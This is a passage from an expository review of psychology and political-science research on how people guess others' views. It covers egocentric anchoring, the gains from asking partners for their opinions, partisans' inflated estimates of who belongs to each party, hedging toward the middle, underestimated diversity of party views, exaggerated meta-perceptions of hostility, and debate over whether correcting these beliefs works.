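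In the first experiment, 70 students read short stories about a man called Tom and heard messages he had left on an answering machine. In one story, Tom sees a comedian and either loves or hates the show. In both versions he leaves the same message, telling a friend that the friend has to see the comedian to believe how hilarious he is. Some students judged whether Tom was being sarcastic, and others judged whether the friend would think so, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). For Tom's real meaning, the averages over all the stories were 0.61 after a bad experience and −0.52 after a good one. For the listener's interpretation, they were 0.34 and −0.27. The listener hears the same words either way and doesn't know what happened, so these last two averages should have been equal. The gap between them was instead about half the gap for Tom's real meaning, which means the students had only partly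 allowed for the listener's ignorance.

If adjustment happens in steps, it should take time and effort. In a second experiment, students with three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear sarcasm 66 percent of the time after a bad experience and 28 percent after a good one. For students encouraged to take their time, the figures were 50 and 45 percent, which did not differ reliably. The hurried students took about 1.0 seconds to give answers that differed from their own interpretation and 0.8 seconds to give answers that matched it.

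Offering a prize also made guesses more accurate. The researchers gave 61 students a taste of Coke and Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of people who hadn't been told could identify the drinks. Students guessed 64.8 percent on average, but those competing for a $50 gift certificate guessed 54.4 percent. In an earlier test, half of the people who hadn't been told identified the drinks correctly, as expected by chance.

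The final experiment tested where people stop adjusting their estimates. Some students estimated how many of 100 readers would take an ambiguous email as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest numbers they found plausible. The table shows the averages for students who were not under time pressure.

| What the students knew | Single estimate | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom had a bad experience | 60.8 | 59.3 to 73.2 |
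| Tom had a good experience | 78.1 | 64.1 to 78.3 |

Both single estimates lie at the end of the range closest to the students' own reading of the email. Estimates from the middle of each range would have been about 66 and 71, only 5 points apart instead of 17. This is hard to explain if people simply give their own view too much weight, because that should shift the range as much as the estimate. A further experiment, in which students nodded or shook their heads while estimating, offers weaker support. The head movements had opposite effects on informed and uninformed students, as the researchers predicted, but neither effect was significant on its own.

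More time and a prize improved guesses in these experiments, but deliberate imagining did not in the later ones. The tasks can explain the difference. Epley and colleagues gave people private information that made their own view a bad guide, so moving away from it usually brought them closer to the truth. Someone guessing a spouse's opinions can't count on this, and extra effort may take them past the right answer.

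### Similar and dissimilar people

Starting from one's own view makes more sense when the other person seems similar. Ames (2004) concluded from a series of studies that people project onto someone who seems like them and stereotype someone who doesn't. Epley and colleagues also expected people to rely less on their own view when judging members of very different groups. *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* provides some support for this. Participants gave their own attitudes and judged those of a similar or dissimilar person. Judgments of the similar person took longer the further they were from the participant's own answer, as expected if people adjust gradually from their own view, but judgments of the dissimilar person showed no such relationship.

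*Strategies for the inference of mental states* (Ishii and Takezawa, 2017) reported four replications of Ames's work, all of which contradicted it. Participants projected regardless of how similar the other person seemed. *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others* (Wang, Simpson and Todd, 2023) extended the adjustment account to people the participants already knew, who varied in similarity and familiarity.

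Similarity therefore probably doesn't switch people cleanly between the two strategies. Projection also can't explain every guess about an out-group, as the Democrats' guess about Republicans and green consumption showed. People may start from their own views and then adjust towards a stereotype, and they could stop too early or go too far depending on how extreme the stereotype is.

### Asking, and seeing what the other person saw

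In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared perspective taking with perspective getting in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner guessed how the other had rated 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before guessing, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all of the statements, or only the odd-numbered or even-numbered ones. Those who asked heard opinions in conversation, without the numbers, so they still had to translate them into ratings.

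| Preparation | Average miss, in points | Exactly right, of 20 | How many they thought were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

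Asking partners about every statement cut the average prediction error by 40 percent. Imagining the partner's perspective caused a statistically significant increase in that error, although the drop in exactly correct predictions could be due to chance. With only about 20 couples per group, the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the advantage of asking is large on every measure. Some of that advantage may have come from partners sticking to what they had just said aloud. People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. The questionnaire's statements were chosen to be unrelated to each other, so asking about some opinions might reveal more about the rest in areas where opinions are related.

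Asking works, but the people who did it hardly noticed. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who had asked about everything rated their confidence at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.30 for the control group, a difference well within chance.

People don't always ask others for their views, even when they can. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) describes three experiments on this. In the first, 46 participants guessed how happy a partner would be with various ways of dividing money between them. They could ask the partner in a chat window that stayed open throughout, but only 12 did. Their guesses were no better than those of participants who didn't ask, perhaps because anyone can judge fairly well from their own feelings what it is like to get 3 when someone else gets 7. Asking did improve predictions in the other two experiments, where participants predicted what prices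 people would expect products to have and what attitudes people held on a wide range of topics. In the experiment on attitudes, 70 percent asked something, but only 12.5 percent asked thoroughly. Confident people were less inclined to ask, and telling participants that asking was the best strategy didn't make them do it more.

A guesser can also get new information without asking anyone. Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, had people estimate a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the same pictures. Looking at the pictures made people substantially more accurate, but they overestimated how well they had done by reading faces. According to PsyPost, people who could choose a method before each guess chose the pictures only about 48 percent of the time, and the pictures worked better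 even when the strangers had tried to make their expressions easy to read.

This method works through projection. The guesser sees the picture, notices their own reaction and assumes that the stranger felt something similar. That assumption is usually right because people react more alike than they realize. The method differs from imagining because the guesser faces the real situation instead of their idea of it. It should work less well where reactions depend on a person's history. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded and learns little about what a lifetime of blindness is like.

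### From one person to a large group

Participants in these experiments mostly guessed about one person at a time, so the results may not carry over to guesses about the values of a large group. In three of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, participants also predicted the answers of an average man and an average woman, but the accuracy results cover only their guesses about the individual partner. Someone guessing about millions of people has to picture who belongs to the group and how its members differ, which doesn't matter when guessing about a spouse.

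Studies that ask people to take the perspective of a whole group often measure outcomes such as empathy or bias rather than accuracy. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* (2020) found, in a museum and in a laboratory, that taking the perspective of American Indians made people feel more empathy but did not reduce harmful biases against them. A reduction in bias would not by itself have shown that people understood American Indians' views any better.

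In *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences*, liberals and conservatives judged how similar other members of their own political group were to themselves. Under time pressure, both groups assumed equal similarity, but with more time, liberals assumed less similarity than conservatives did. This extra adjustment makes liberals more accurate only if their group really is that varied.

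Perspective getting is also harder with a group. The guesser can learn what a partner thinks from one conversation, but to learn what a group thinks, they have to ask several people without favoring those who are easiest to reach or most eager to talk.

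## Surveys of what partisans think the other side is like

Researchers have often surveyed people's guesses about whole groups. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers from the previous two decades, mostly in economics, in which people outside the laboratory estimated what others think, do or are like. The papers measured 434 beliefs, on subjects from party politics to tax evasion, and contain more than a million observations.

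Bursztyn and Yang counted an answer as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that measure, a majority of respondents answered correctly for only 20 percent of the beliefs. The errors also tended to fall on one side of the truth. For almost half of the beliefs, people who erred in the more common direction outnumbered those who erred in the other by more than 2.5 to 1. In the United States, for example, more than eleven people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it.

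Eight of the papers asked about both an in-group and an out-group, and five of those covered Democrats and Republicans. On more than half of the beliefs, people were more often right about their own group, and their errors about it were less lopsided. In 17 papers that allow a comparison between people's guesses and their own views, people tended to believe that their in-group agreed with them and that the out-group held the opposite view. Simple projection would make them think that both groups agreed with them. Part of this pattern would appear even if everyone guessed perfectly, because Democrats and Republicans really do disagree, and people's views tend to match their own party's better than the other's.

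The review may overstate how often people are wrong, because researchers are probably more likely to publish a study when people guess wrong than when they guess right. It also overlaps with the evidence for the theory of stereotypes, since 60 of the beliefs in its main analysis come from Bordalo and colleagues' work on liberals and conservatives. Like nearly all such research, it treats people's reports about themselves as the truth, but when people have something to hide, others' guesses about them may be more accurate than their own reports.

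In many of the papers, participants then received correct information, and the results support the prediction that new information raises accuracy. Beliefs moved in the intended direction in all but one of these papers. In about 40 percent of the studies, they moved at least halfway to the truth.

The psychologist Lee Jussim and colleagues, by contrast, have compared people's beliefs about groups with measured differences between those groups, and they argue that many of the beliefs are roughly right. Much of their evidence consists of correlations, which can be high even when people greatly exaggerate the differences. Critics such as Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian argue that stereotypes mostly aren't beliefs about percentages. For example, someone can agree that mosquitoes carry malaria while knowing that very few of them do.

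### Who people think belongs to each party

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belong to each of four groups that people associate with that party. They took the true shares from large national surveys. On average, respondents thought that 32 percent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6 percent are, and that 38 percent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent do. The table separates the guesses by the respondent's party.

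| Group | True share | Democrats' guess | Republicans' guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Among Democrats** | | | |
| Black | 23.9% | 39.4% | 46.4% |
| Union members | 10.5% | 36.8% | 43.5% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
| **Among Republicans** | | | |
| Earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Evangelical | 34.3% | 43.7% | 43.2% |
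| Southern | 35.7% | 44.4% | 39.7% |
| 65 or older | 21.3% | 44.2% | 38.3% |

In every row, members of the other party guessed higher. But people's guesses about their own party were also too high, by about 18 points on average, compared with 25 points for guesses about the other party. Dislike of the other side, or not knowing anyone on it, could explain the extra 7 points but not the 18-point error about their own party.

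Ahler and Sood summarize the bias as an average overestimate of 342 percent, but this figure depends heavily on one group. The average guess for high earners is 17 times the true share, and without that group the overestimate falls to about 157 percent. Across the eight groups, the average guess has a correlation of 0.64 with the true share, although it is 20 points too high on average. These beliefs therefore look much more accurate when judged by correlation than by the size of the errors.

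### Hedging toward the middle

Some of the error may have nothing to do with politics. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who are unsure of a percentage shift their answer toward a more central value, based on what they expect of percentages in general. They therefore overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate that of large ones, whatever the groups are. This can be a sensible way to guess, because an impression built from a few acquaintances and news stories is unreliable, and if it suggests an extreme value, the truth is probably less extreme.

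Suppose someone has the correct impression that 6.3 percent of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual, but isn't confident in it. If they give that figure the same weight as a middle value of 50 percent, they will answer (6.3 + 50) / 2 = 28 percent. The average answer in the survey was 32 percent. A large group would also average 28 percent if half of them knew the exact figure and the other half picked a number between 0 and 100 at random. This deliberately crude model comes from *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025), a blog post by a former mathematical psychologist who was angry about a viral claim that Americans think one in five people is transgender.

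Applying the same calculation to all eight of Ahler and Sood's groups gives these results:

| Group | True share | Hedged guess | Average guess in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black Democrats | 23.9% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Union members | 10.5% | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 29.4% | 28.7% |
| Earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 26.1% | 38.2% |
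| Evangelical | 34.3% | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Southern | 35.7% | 42.9% | 40.4% |
| 65 or older | 21.3% | 35.7% | 39.1% |

A rule that contains no information about either party produces about four fifths of the average error. It leaves no overestimate unexplained for atheists, evangelicals and Southerners. The largest unexplained overestimates are for high earners (12 points) and union members (9 points). But the weight of one half is only an illustration, and the rule would explain less of the error if people hedged less.

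Extensive evidence shows that people hedge. Guay and colleagues analyzed 100,170 estimates of demographic group sizes from 22 countries and found that hedging explained the errors far better than biases toward particular groups. People made the same errors about groups that nobody has strong feelings about, such as Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine. *The psychophysics of society* reports that some errors change direction after correcting for hedging. For example, Americans appear to overestimate the number of Asian Americans, but their underlying impression seems to be too low.

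Americans also overestimate how many people in the whole population are gay, lesbian or bisexual, which makes the figures for Democrats look less like a belief about Democrats in particular. When YouGov asked about adults in general, respondents put gays and lesbians at 30 percent (the true figure is about 3 percent) and bisexuals at 29 percent (about 4 percent). Ahler and Sood's respondents gave similar estimates for gay, lesbian and bisexual people among Democrats alone.

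Hedging toward 50 percent doesn't explain every overestimate, because it can't push an estimate above 50. In the same polling data, which *Some notes on probability judgement* reanalyzes, people estimated that 54 percent of adults own guns, when the true figure is 32. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, the psychologists Kardosh and Sklar (2026) make the same argument from experiments in which people looked at sets of faces and estimated how many were Black. When the true share was 45 percent, the average estimate was above 50. They argue that members of a minority stand out and are easier to remember, so people form an inflated impression before anyone asks them for a number.

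Their other evidence is more contested. People overestimated Black faces more than White faces when each made up a quarter of the set, which hedging alone wouldn't predict. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, dispute that this difference arises because people know which groups are minorities in society. Kardosh and Sklar, who accept that people also hedge, cite a preregistered replication that found the difference again, but a replication alone can't show what causes it.

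Bursztyn and Yang found little sign of hedging in the studies they reviewed. If people erred mainly by moving their guesses toward the middle, they should have been right more often when the truth was near the middle, and they weren't. But most of the beliefs in those studies concern opinions, while Guay and colleagues studied the sizes of groups. People may hedge less about opinions, perhaps because they feel they know what the other party thinks.

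### What the checks on party composition rule out

Ahler and Sood anticipated several objections and tested three of them in an experiment with 382 online workers. One group answered the original questions, and each other group answered under a condition designed to remove a possible source of error.

The first possibility was that partisans exaggerate on purpose to express their feelings about a party. Some participants could therefore earn a bonus of five cents for every answer within five points of the truth, which could more than double their pay. Their answers were no more accurate than those of participants without the bonus. This makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but it isn't evidence against hedging, because someone who hedges is already trying to be accurate.

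People might also lose track of what the percentages are out of. They might give figures that add up to 150 if they are asked separately about Black, White and Latino Democrats. A second group had to fill in every category and make the total 100. This lowered the average error by only about 2 points out of 23. The guess for Black Democrats fell from 36 to 28 percent and the guess for evangelical Republicans from 47 to 39, but the guess for Southern Republicans rose from 42 to 61.

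The answers from this second group are the best evidence that people both hedge and hold party stereotypes. They estimated that 45 percent of Republicans were 65 or older, when the true figure is 21 percent. Hedging toward an even split can't produce an estimate that high, because an even split across three or more age groups gives each at most a third. People also underestimated the groups that least fit each party's image.

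| Group | True share | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans earning under $50,000 | 41% | 19% |
| Republicans aged 18 to 39 | 33% | 16% |
| Republicans who aren't Christian | 19% | 12% |
| White Democrats | 60% | 42% |
| Protestant Democrats | 45% | 26% |

Hedging would normally make people overestimate a group as small as non-Christian Republicans. The stereotype theory of Bordalo and colleagues predicts instead that people will underestimate the group, because being non-Christian is less common among Republicans than among other Americans. The exact figures are uncertain because only about 50 people answered for each party.

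The last check tested whether the errors arose because people don't know how common each group is in the country. Participants answered with a slider that started at the group's true share of the adult population. Their guesses became less accurate, and the average for high-earning Republicans rose from 32 to 39 percent. A follow-up study found that sliders alone might raise answers by about 3 points, too little to hide a large improvement.

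Participants who could see the true population figure probably didn't literally believe that 39 percent of Republicans earn over $250,000. If 2 percent of adults earn that much and 40 percent of adults are Republicans, high earners could make up at most 5 percent of the party, even if all of them were Republicans. The participants probably had a strong impression that Republicans are rich and didn't know how to express it as a percentage, so the direction of their answer is much more informative than its size.

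Two further results suggest that the errors are partly about the parties. When Ahler and Sood also asked about the population as a whole, people gave lower figures than they had for the parties, so party labels add to the general overestimate. And for seven of the eight groups, people who followed political news most closely made the largest errors. According to *The psychophysics of society*, people hedge more when they are less certain about politics or numbers, so regular news readers should hedge less and make smaller errors. Ahler and Sood suspect that people learn the stereotypes from the news, though their survey can't show whether the news reading or the stereotypes came first.

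Beliefs about who belongs to a party also affect beliefs about what its supporters want. In other experiments by Ahler and Sood, partisans who learned the other party's true composition came to see its supporters as less extreme. This fits Amin and colleagues' account, in which people misjudge a group's opinion because they picture the wrong mix of members.

### Placing twenty people instead of one

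Surveys about policy usually ask people to place the "average" or "typical" member of a party on a scale, for example from strongly opposing to strongly supporting gun control. A single point can't show how much someone thinks the party's members disagree. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl measured this in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes* (2024), which reports five studies with 9,405 Americans in total. Each participant gave their own view on abortion access, border control or gun control on an 11-point scale, then placed 20 tokens on the same scale to show where 20 Democrats would stand, and 20 more for Republicans. The average position of each party's tokens shows where the participant thinks the party stands, and their standard deviation shows how much the participant thinks its members differ.

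In the study whose participants best matched the US population, people thought each party was less than half as varied as it is. The table shows, in scale points, how far the standard deviation of their tokens fell below the actual standard deviation.

| Whose views | Shortfall when Democrats guessed | Shortfall when Republicans guessed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Republicans | 1.46 | 1.55 |

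People underestimated the variety in their own party almost as much as in the other party. Democrats were slightly closer to the truth about Republicans than Republicans were. This is surprising, because most of the partisans people know are presumably in their own party, and those friends and relatives don't all agree.

The task itself doesn't seem to cause the error. When Dias and colleagues asked other participants to place tokens representing fans of two rival baseball teams on a scale of which team was better, the participants put the tokens close together near the ends. When asked about preferences for blue or pink, they spread the tokens widely. People who were good with numbers judged the spread of party views no better than people who weren't. The number of tokens can't explain the error, since 20 people drawn at random from the real distribution would understate its standard deviation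 by only a few percent.

Researchers can easily miss this error if they combine everyone's answers. If half of the participants put all 20 Republicans at 7 and the other half put them all at 9, each participant sees no disagreement among Republicans, but the combined tokens have a standard deviation of 1. In the real data, the combined tokens looked roughly like the true distribution of views. To measure how much disagreement people perceive, researchers have to calculate the spread of each participant's tokens and then average those spreads.

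People who thought the other party was more varied liked it more and worried less that it would break democratic rules. These relationships were modest (about 0.15 standard deviations) but held after allowing for how extreme people thought the average member was. People who dislike a party may be quicker to see its supporters as all the same, so these relationships don't show that believing in variety causes warmth.

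### Which errors depend on the question

On the token question, participants in the representative study by Dias and colleagues did not, on average, exaggerate how far apart the parties stand. Much earlier research, including the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used, had found that people do. Democrats' guesses about the average Republican and Republicans' guesses about the average Democrat were both, on average, within a tenth of a point of the true value. Only Republicans judging their own party reliably exaggerated, by about a quarter of a point. Individual participants still made errors, but about as many guessed too moderate as too extreme.

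To see whether the question was responsible, the researchers in another study randomly assigned people to place tokens or give a single answer. The ranges cover the three policy issues.

| Measure | Distance between the parties, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Real difference | 3.0 to 3.7 |
| Tokens | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| Single answer for each party | 5.7 to 6.4 |

The single-answer question made the parties look further apart. In a later study, people who gave extreme answers in one format tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.84). Dias and colleagues think people answer a quick question with whichever example comes to mind first. Consistent with this, people placed their more extreme tokens first and added moderates later, both for their own party and for the other. On this view, the usual single-answer question measures a stereotype of a party more than a considered belief about all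 its members.

That explanation covers only part of the exaggeration. Using the midpoints of the ranges, people overstated the difference by 2.7 points when they gave single answers and by about 1.65 when they used tokens, so changing the question removed roughly 40 percent of the error. The remaining 60 percent conflicts with the near-perfect averages in the representative study, possibly because the second study recruited online workers, who may follow politics more closely than most people. Ahler and Sood found that the keenest news readers were the least accurate. The finding that people don't exaggerate the average therefore rests mainly on one sample, and on three issues that were already highly partisan.

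When Dias and colleagues offered money for accurate token placements, people made their average placement less extreme in some cases, but they didn't spread the tokens any more widely. Some of the exaggeration therefore seems to come from carelessness or from wanting to make a point about the other party. The unchanged spread suggests that people really do picture parties as more uniform than they are.

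Underestimating the variety within a party is the most robust of these errors, although only the token question has measured it directly here. Ahler and Sood's results support it indirectly, because people who forget about young Republicans and white Democrats leave out much of each party's variety. The exaggerated distance between the parties depends much more on how researchers ask about it. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiment on green consumption, Democrats rated a "typical" Republican, so their 1.57-point error may well be larger than it would have been with tokens. People still give inflated guesses about who belongs to each party when they are paid for accuracy and when their answers must add up to 100 percent, but much of the inflation probably reflects hedging.

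People were about 7 points less accurate about who belongs to the other party than about who belongs to their own, but they misjudged the spread of views in both parties to nearly the same extent. Belonging to a group evidently gives people some idea of who else is in it, but not of how much its members disagree.

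## Surveys of how partisans think the other side sees them and would act

Surveys also measure meta-perceptions, which are people's guesses about what the other party thinks of them. A Democrat, for example, first rates how warmly they feel toward each party, from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm), and then guesses how Republicans would rate each party. Researchers compare these guesses with Republicans' own ratings.

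In a harsher version, respondents see the "Ascent of Man", a picture of the popular idea of evolutionary progress, and rate how "evolved" Democrats and Republicans are from 0 to 100. The dehumanization score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. Someone who gives their own party 90 and the other party 65 scores 25. If they think members of the other party would reverse this more strongly, rating themselves 90 and the respondent's party 40, they expect those members to score 50.

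Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and followed another 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, and each party thought the other's hostility toward it was about twice as strong as the other party reported. At least 70 percent of each party overestimated the other's hostility, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*. Strongly liberal Democrats and strongly conservative Republicans overestimated it most.

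"Twice" is a summary of errors that differ a lot in size. The nonprofit Beyond Conflict, a partner in the research, published separate ratings in *America's Divided Mind*:

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Actual rating | What the rated party expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How human Democrats consider Republicans | 83 | 28 |
| How human Republicans consider Democrats | 80 | 48 |
| How warmly Democrats feel toward Republicans | 28 | 15 |
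| How warmly Republicans feel toward Democrats | 34 | 17 |

Both parties misjudged the humanity ratings by far more than the warmth ratings, partly because the warmth ratings were so low that guesses could not fall much below them. Hedging toward the middle explained much of the error about who belongs to each party, but it can't explain most of these figures. It would have raised the guesses about warmth and could not have pulled Republicans' guess about their humanity rating below 50. Only the Democrats' guess of 48 is about what someone with no idea might say.

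In *Metadehumanization erodes democratic norms during the 2020 presidential election*, Landry, Ihm and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with online workers in the days around the election. Democrats expected a dehumanization score of 50 from Republicans, who reported 20. Republicans expected 52 from Democrats, who reported 31. Both parties expected almost the same score, so Republicans were more accurate only because Democrats reported a higher one.

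### How the other side will react

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, gave participants scenarios in which one party tries to change a rule in a way that could hurt the other, for example by requiring the other party's sitting governor to disclose their taxes. Some read that their own party was doing this and estimated, from 1 to 100, how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it and rated their own dislike.

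In the first experiment, with 408 people, the guesses were too high by an odds ratio of 4.5, which means that if the real average were 50, the guess would be about 82. A third group read only about "Party A" and "Party B", and their guesses were nearly as inflated, so stereotypes about Democrats or Republicans can't be the whole explanation. People seem to expect strong reactions from anyone on the losing side of a political contest.

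In a fourth experiment, with a sample of 536 people matched to the US population, some participants guessed how another member of their own party would react to the other party's move. If the real average were again 50, these guesses would average about 58, and guesses about the other party about 68. So part of the error appears whenever people guess about someone else, and a larger part appears only with the opposing party.

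The error also depends on the situation. When 499 people read about a party doing something that helped its opponents or gave up an advantage, Lees and Cikara found no sign that they misjudged the other party's reaction. In scenarios about conflicts between men and women, women overestimated how much men would object, but men's guesses about women were not reliably wrong. Men and women made similar guesses, and the men's were closer because women objected more than men did. The men were therefore not better judges, and neither was the more accurate group in the election survey.

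In all these studies, the guesses were less wrong than they appear if participants played down their own hostility.

### Expecting the other side to break the rules

Partisans also have beliefs about what their opponents would do with power. These beliefs concern the other party's conduct rather than its opinion of one's own party, so they aren't strictly meta-perceptions, but researchers often study the two together.

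Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, asked partisans about seven ways of undermining democracy, such as ignoring rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in towns that support it. Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. On average, partisans thought their opponents would probably or definitely do more than five of the seven, while the real figure was about 1.35. Random answers would average only about half of the seven, so neither guessing nor hedging can produce an average above five.

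The same may not be true of beliefs about violence. In *Democrats overestimate Republicans' support for political violence more than vice versa*, Democrats estimated that 29.6 percent of Republicans support political violence, while 1.83 percent of Republicans said they did. The preprint describes this as an overestimate of 1,517 percent. But if Democrats hedged by answering halfway between the true figure and 50 percent, they would say 26 percent, so hedging could account for most of the error.

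In a survey of 1,973 people, Braley and colleagues found that the more partisans thought their opponents were willing to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. This can be a reasonable response. Voters protect democracy by abandoning leaders of their own party who break the rules, but they may lose an election by doing so. Taking that risk makes sense if the other party's voters would do the same. If each side expects the other to stand by its rule-breakers, neither will punish its own, even though both would prefer fair elections.

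The survey result could also reflect projection, since people who are willing to cheat may assume that everyone else is too. To separate the two explanations, Braley and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, and told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had believed. The participants then became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who break them. Projection can't explain that change, because the new information was about the opponents. According to Druckman, support for undemocratic acts fell by 25 percent.

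### Errors about one's own side

The small error about fellow party members in Lees and Cikara's experiment is part of a wider pattern. The preprint *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance* reports four online studies with 7,082 participants in total. Partisans gave their own views on a seven-point scale and estimated the average answer in their own party. The intolerance questions asked, for instance, whether they would dislike more cooperation between the parties and how uncomfortable they would be with close friends from the other party. The supplementary information gives these averages for a survey of 1,103 people, where higher numbers mean more intolerant or more extreme:

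| Subject | Republicans' own answers | Their guess about Republicans | Democrats' own answers | Their guess about Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intolerance of the other party | 3.20 | 3.99 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Undemocratic acts and violence | 2.13 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.13 |
| Restricting the other party's speech | 3.93 | 4.04 | 4.62 | 4.54 |
| Policy views | 4.59 | 4.89 | 5.45 | 5.42 |

Intolerance was the only subject on which both parties were badly wrong. Partisans were roughly right about their own party's support for restricting speech, and Democrats were right about their party's policy views. Another survey, of 846 people, found larger errors about undemocratic acts and speech, but both parties' largest error was again about intolerance, though only narrowly for Democrats.

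Projection can't cause these errors, because it averages out when a party's members guess about their own party. Hedging, which pulls guesses toward the middle of the scale, also explains the pattern poorly. Guesses about intolerance are almost at the midpoint of 4, but the true answers about undemocratic acts are much further from the midpoint, and guesses about those acts are only slightly closer to it. A more likely explanation is that hostile party members are more visible than friendly ones, although these surveys don't test that.

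People who think their party is intolerant may hide their own tolerance, which would make the party look even more intolerant. In one of the studies, participants who thought their fellow partisans held more extreme views were less willing to share their own opinion. But the relationship was very weak, with participants' own views and their beliefs about their party together explaining only 0.4 percent of the variation in how likely they said they were to share.

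*Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, an overview of recent research, describes similar results from two other teams. Research by You and Lee found that partisans overestimate how much most members of their own side want them to dislike the other party. Pradella found that partisans feel more empathy for the other side than they expect fellow partisans to feel. A simulated Republican should therefore rate other Republicans as noticeably less tolerant than it rates itself.

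### Unstable answers and weak corrections

If exaggerated beliefs make people hostile, correcting those beliefs should reduce the hostility. Lees and Cikara tested this by showing people how the other party had actually reacted to a scenario. Afterwards, their belief that the other party was being deliberately obstructive was about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no remaining effect a week later, but many participants had dropped out and the follow-up was probably too small to detect one. In three larger studies with 4,154 people, Landry, Schooler and Willer corrected participants' beliefs about how much the other party dehumanized them. The participants' own dehumanization of the other party was still lower after a week.

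Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, made the main case against correcting these beliefs. Their team overlaps with the one that ran the token studies. They surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly and found that individuals' beliefs about the other party varied a great deal between surveys. They concluded that these beliefs are too weakly held to be an important cause of hostility, and that for many people, ordinary variation would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month. They also combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. In new experiments with 2,846 people, they changed beliefs about who the other party's supporters are, what policies they want and whether they support undemocratic practices. These changes did not consistently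 reduce hostility or support for violence or undemocratic practices.

The new experiments are the most damaging part of the case because one of them corrected much the same belief as Braley and colleagues had, but produced no consistent benefit. The argument from instability is less conclusive. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's answer by 4 points, while each person's answer also moves up or down by 20 points at random from month to month. The random movements will hide the correction in any one person's answers, but they cancel out across thousands of people, so the average will stay 4 points lower unless the effect fades. Only a follow-up survey can show whether it does.

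Random variation also makes real relationships look weaker. If half of the variance in people's answers is random, a true correlation of 0.5 between feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing others will show up as about 0.35. Unstable answers therefore don't prove that the underlying impression has no effect. Some of the change in answers may not be random. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used a panel from the 2020 election to study what accompanies changes in one person's beliefs separately from what accompanies differences between people, and found different patterns.

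Average answers change much less over time than individual ones. In Landry and colleagues' election survey, the dehumanization that Democrats expected from Republicans fell only from 50 to 48 after the result, and what Republicans expected from Democrats stayed between 51 and 52. Moore-Berg and colleagues also found that the exaggeration was consistent over time. Most partisans seem to have a vague but lasting impression that the other side despises them, and turn it into a different number each time someone asks. Partisans do exaggerate as a group, but one person's answer on one day is weak evidence about that person.

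Defenders of corrections can point to results elsewhere. Druckman cites a project that tested 25 ways of strengthening democratic attitudes, where corrections produced half of the successful results, and another that found a correction effective in 25 of 26 countries. Beyond Conflict later published a guide for people who want to use corrections, *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025). *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people became much more willing to talk to opponents after learning that opponents were less closed-minded than they had assumed.

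Corrections may work best on attitudes closely related to the belief they correct. Learning that the other side is willing to listen is directly relevant to whether someone would talk to them, while learning how many Republicans are rich is much less relevant to whether someone opposes political violence. This would reconcile many of the results, but not the disagreement about undemocratic practices.

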